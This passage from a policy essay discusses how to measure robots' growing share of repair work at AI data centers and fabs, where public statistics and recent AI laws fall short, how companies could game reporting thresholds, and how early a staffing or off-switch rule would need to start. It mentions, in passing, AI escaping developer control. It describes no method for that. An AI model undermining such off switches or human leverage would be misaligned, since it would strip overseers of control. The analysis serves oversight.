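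Particular indicators can also miss more ordinary changes, such as leaving broken servers in place or using AI to guide unskilled workers. Those changes would still show up in other measurements, such as survival time and training time.

### What outsiders can see

Public statistics cover a fair amount of the AI stack, but they are mostly counts of people and machines, which are little help in judging whether the people are still needed.

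| Source | What outsiders can learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Labor surveys | How many people work as power-line repairers or chip-processing technicians | Which tasks they do and how long the work could wait |
| US workplace-safety reports | Hours worked each year at many factories | Visits by equipment makers' technicians |
| Energy data | Each power plant's capacity, output and fuel, and the length of power cuts | Who repairs the equipment and how often |
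| Robot shipments | Industrial robots installed, by country and industry | What the robots do and whether people control them |
| Company filings | Staff, spending and sometimes output | Failed trials and repair records |

The US occupational classification has no separate category for data-center technicians. It divides them among broader groups, such as computer support and equipment repair, so even their total number is uncertain.

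The companies keep the records that would matter most, including repair tickets, the number of times people rescued a robot, stocks of spare parts and remote operators' hours. Companies that make robot software may also know how many robots use it and how often it fails. Trade restrictions could make robots harder to track. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds. The best public figures on humanoid production come from Unitree, a Chinese company, and would be less useful for tracking robots in American data centers if private American firms supplied those robots.

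New AI laws do little to open these records. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

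None of these main requirements covers physical automation. They concern the dangers of AI models, such as helping someone make a weapon or escaping their developer's control. They also apply only to companies that develop the models, so a chip fab, a power company or a firm that only rents out data-center space wouldn't have to report anything. SB 53's whistleblower protections mainly cover employees whose job is to manage safety risks. They probably wouldn't protect a technician who told a reporter about repair robots, which is how the public learned of Meta's trials.

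Lawmakers could fix part of this with a short addition to such laws, requiring the owners of large AI data centers to report each year how many hours people, including contractors and remote operators, spent on hands-on repair and how often robots needed help. The companies already keep most of these records, so reporting would cost them little. Fabs would object more strongly because of their trade secrets, but inspectors could check the records, as surveyors do on ships, and publish only a total.

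### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. People change their behavior to get the number they want, so the number stops tracking what it used to measure.

Suppose a law requires extra staff at any data center where robots do more than 10% of repair work. At one site, a month's repairs would take people 1,150 hours, and robots do 150 hours' worth, or 13%. The company has a technician tap "approve" on a screen before half of the robots' jobs, and reports those jobs as human work with robotic assistance. The reported share falls to 6.5%, below the threshold, although the robots do the same work as before and the site could still complete every repair without that technician.

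The same company may have had the opposite motive a year earlier, when a high number would have impressed investors. The reported share could therefore fall in the month the law took effect, and a reader might conclude that people had regained some leverage.

A better definition makes this trick harder. The net share, which is based on the hours people actually work, would hardly change, because tapping a screen takes seconds. Inspectors could also check how often the technician refused a job or changed what the robot was about to do. If that never happened in a thousand approvals, the approval was a formality. Unannounced visits would also help. Still, companies will always know their own operations better than inspectors do, so comparing several measures would be safer than relying on one.

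### How many years a reading leaves

Suppose an automated share is 1% today and doubles every year. It passes 10% after 3.3 years, 25% after 4.6 and 50% after 5.6, and reaches 100% after 6.6. The table shows how much time remains at each reading on this path and two other possible ones.

| Current reading | Years left if the share doubles every year | Years left if it doubles every six months | Years left if its odds double every year |
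|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.7 | 9.8 |
| 25% | 2 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 6.6 |

The last column describes an S-shaped curve, in which growth slows as the automated share approaches 100%. The odds are the automated share divided by the remaining human share, and the years in that column run until the automated share reaches 99%. Lee's view that the last 1% of a job is the hardest fits this column better than the first. But the two paths would be hard to tell apart early on. After three years, the automated share would be 8.0% on the first column's path, with less than four years left, and 7.5% on the S-shaped curve, with more than ten years left.

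Waiting for a high reading is therefore risky. Many people would find a reading of 50% reassuring because humans would still do half the work, but if the machine share kept doubling every year, machines would do all of it one year later. Even that may overstate the warning time, because people can lose their leverage well before machines do all the work.

Laws usually take longer than a year. California's SB 53 became law about nine months after its introduction in January 2025 and came into force in January 2026, but it followed a broader bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. New York's RAISE Act takes effect nearly two years after its introduction. The European Union's AI Act became law more than three years after it was proposed, and its main obligations start even later.

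Rules about staffing can be much slower. In July 2013, a runaway train with a crew of one exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, while carrying crude oil, killing 47 people. In 2016 the US Federal Railroad Administration proposed requiring at least two crew members on most trains. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, made a new one in 2022, and issued a final rule in 2024. This took eight years even though the rule concerned a single, well-understood job that was easy to count.

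The time that a response takes determines how early the alarm has to sound. If a response takes *R* years and the share doubles every *d* years, the latest safe reading is

$$x = 2^{-R/d}$$

If robots' share of hands-on repair doubles every year, a response that takes two years has to start by the time the share reaches 25%. A four-year response has to start by about 6%, and an eight-year response, like the railroad rule, by 0.4%. The share at large American data centers is probably below 1% and may already be about 0.4%. On this path, a government that wanted a similar staffing rule for data centers would have to start now.

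Publication delays leave less time to respond. If officials measure the share every May and publish it the next April, a share that doubles every year will have nearly doubled by the time anyone reads it. When the published figure is 10%, the actual share would be about 19%, which leaves 2.4 years instead of 3.3. A response that takes two years would have to start by the time the published figure reaches about 13%, instead of 25%.

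Lawmakers could save most of this time by passing a law now that requires certain steps as soon as a published measure exceeds, say, 5%. The debate, drafting and court cases would then happen while robots still did very little, and *R* would shrink from years to the months needed to carry out the steps.

### What a threshold could trigger

Disclosure is the least burdensome step and should come first. Once robots did 1 or 2% of the repair work at a large operator, the law could require more detailed reports, perhaps quarterly instead of annually. At 5 or 10%, an inspector could ask the operator to run a planned absence trial, which would show whether the robots' growing share of the work had made the operator less dependent on people.

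Required human posts would come later and cost more. Keeping 20 people on site at all times takes about 84 workers. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost $12.6 million a year, which is small for a site that cost tens of billions of dollars to build. But if lawmakers also required one person at all times at each of 10,000 remote substations and pumping stations, that would take another 42,000 workers, most of whom would have very little to do. At $100,000 each, they would cost $4.2 billion a year.

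A required post also provides much less leverage than it appears to. If robots do all the repairs, a technician's walkout stops the site only if somebody enforces the staffing rule, as with reactor operators. To preserve physical leverage, the law would have to reserve some critical work for people, such as restarting the cooling system by hand after a failure. This would deliberately keep the weakness that shut down Microsoft's data center in Sydney. As hospitals and power grids came to depend on AI, the resulting longer outages would harm the public.

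Governments might reasonably decide that this kind of leverage is not worth keeping, and use the warning to strengthen other controls while people still have some bargaining power. They could require tested off switches that no software can override, or establish legal authority to disconnect a site from the grid. Technicians could threaten to strike for off switches, as Samsung's workers did for bonuses, but only while their employer still needs them.

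False alarms are likely, especially if officials track many indicators. Suppose they track four in each of five countries, and each of the 20 has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by accident in a given year. If these accidental crossings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% a year. Requiring two indicators to cross in the same year cuts that to 26%. A threshold based on humanoid shipments would already have given a false alarm in 2025, since few of the new robots did useful jobs.

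A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to extra paperwork, but could discredit the whole effort if it leads to thousands of pointless jobs. Missing a real loss of leverage could be worse than either. Once technicians have left for other work and newer machines have no room for people to work on them by hand, a government would need years to train people and change the equipment. It makes sense to set low thresholds for disclosure and trials, which are cheap and easy to reverse, and to demand stronger evidence before requiring human posts.

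An AI company could also respond to thresholds by building its most heavily automated sites in a state or country without them, and the indicators would then stay low where the rule applied. Governments would therefore need data on a company's sites worldwide, which a single country could demand as a condition for selling AI services there. The company would have some reason to comply while it still needed that country's customers, chips or electricity.
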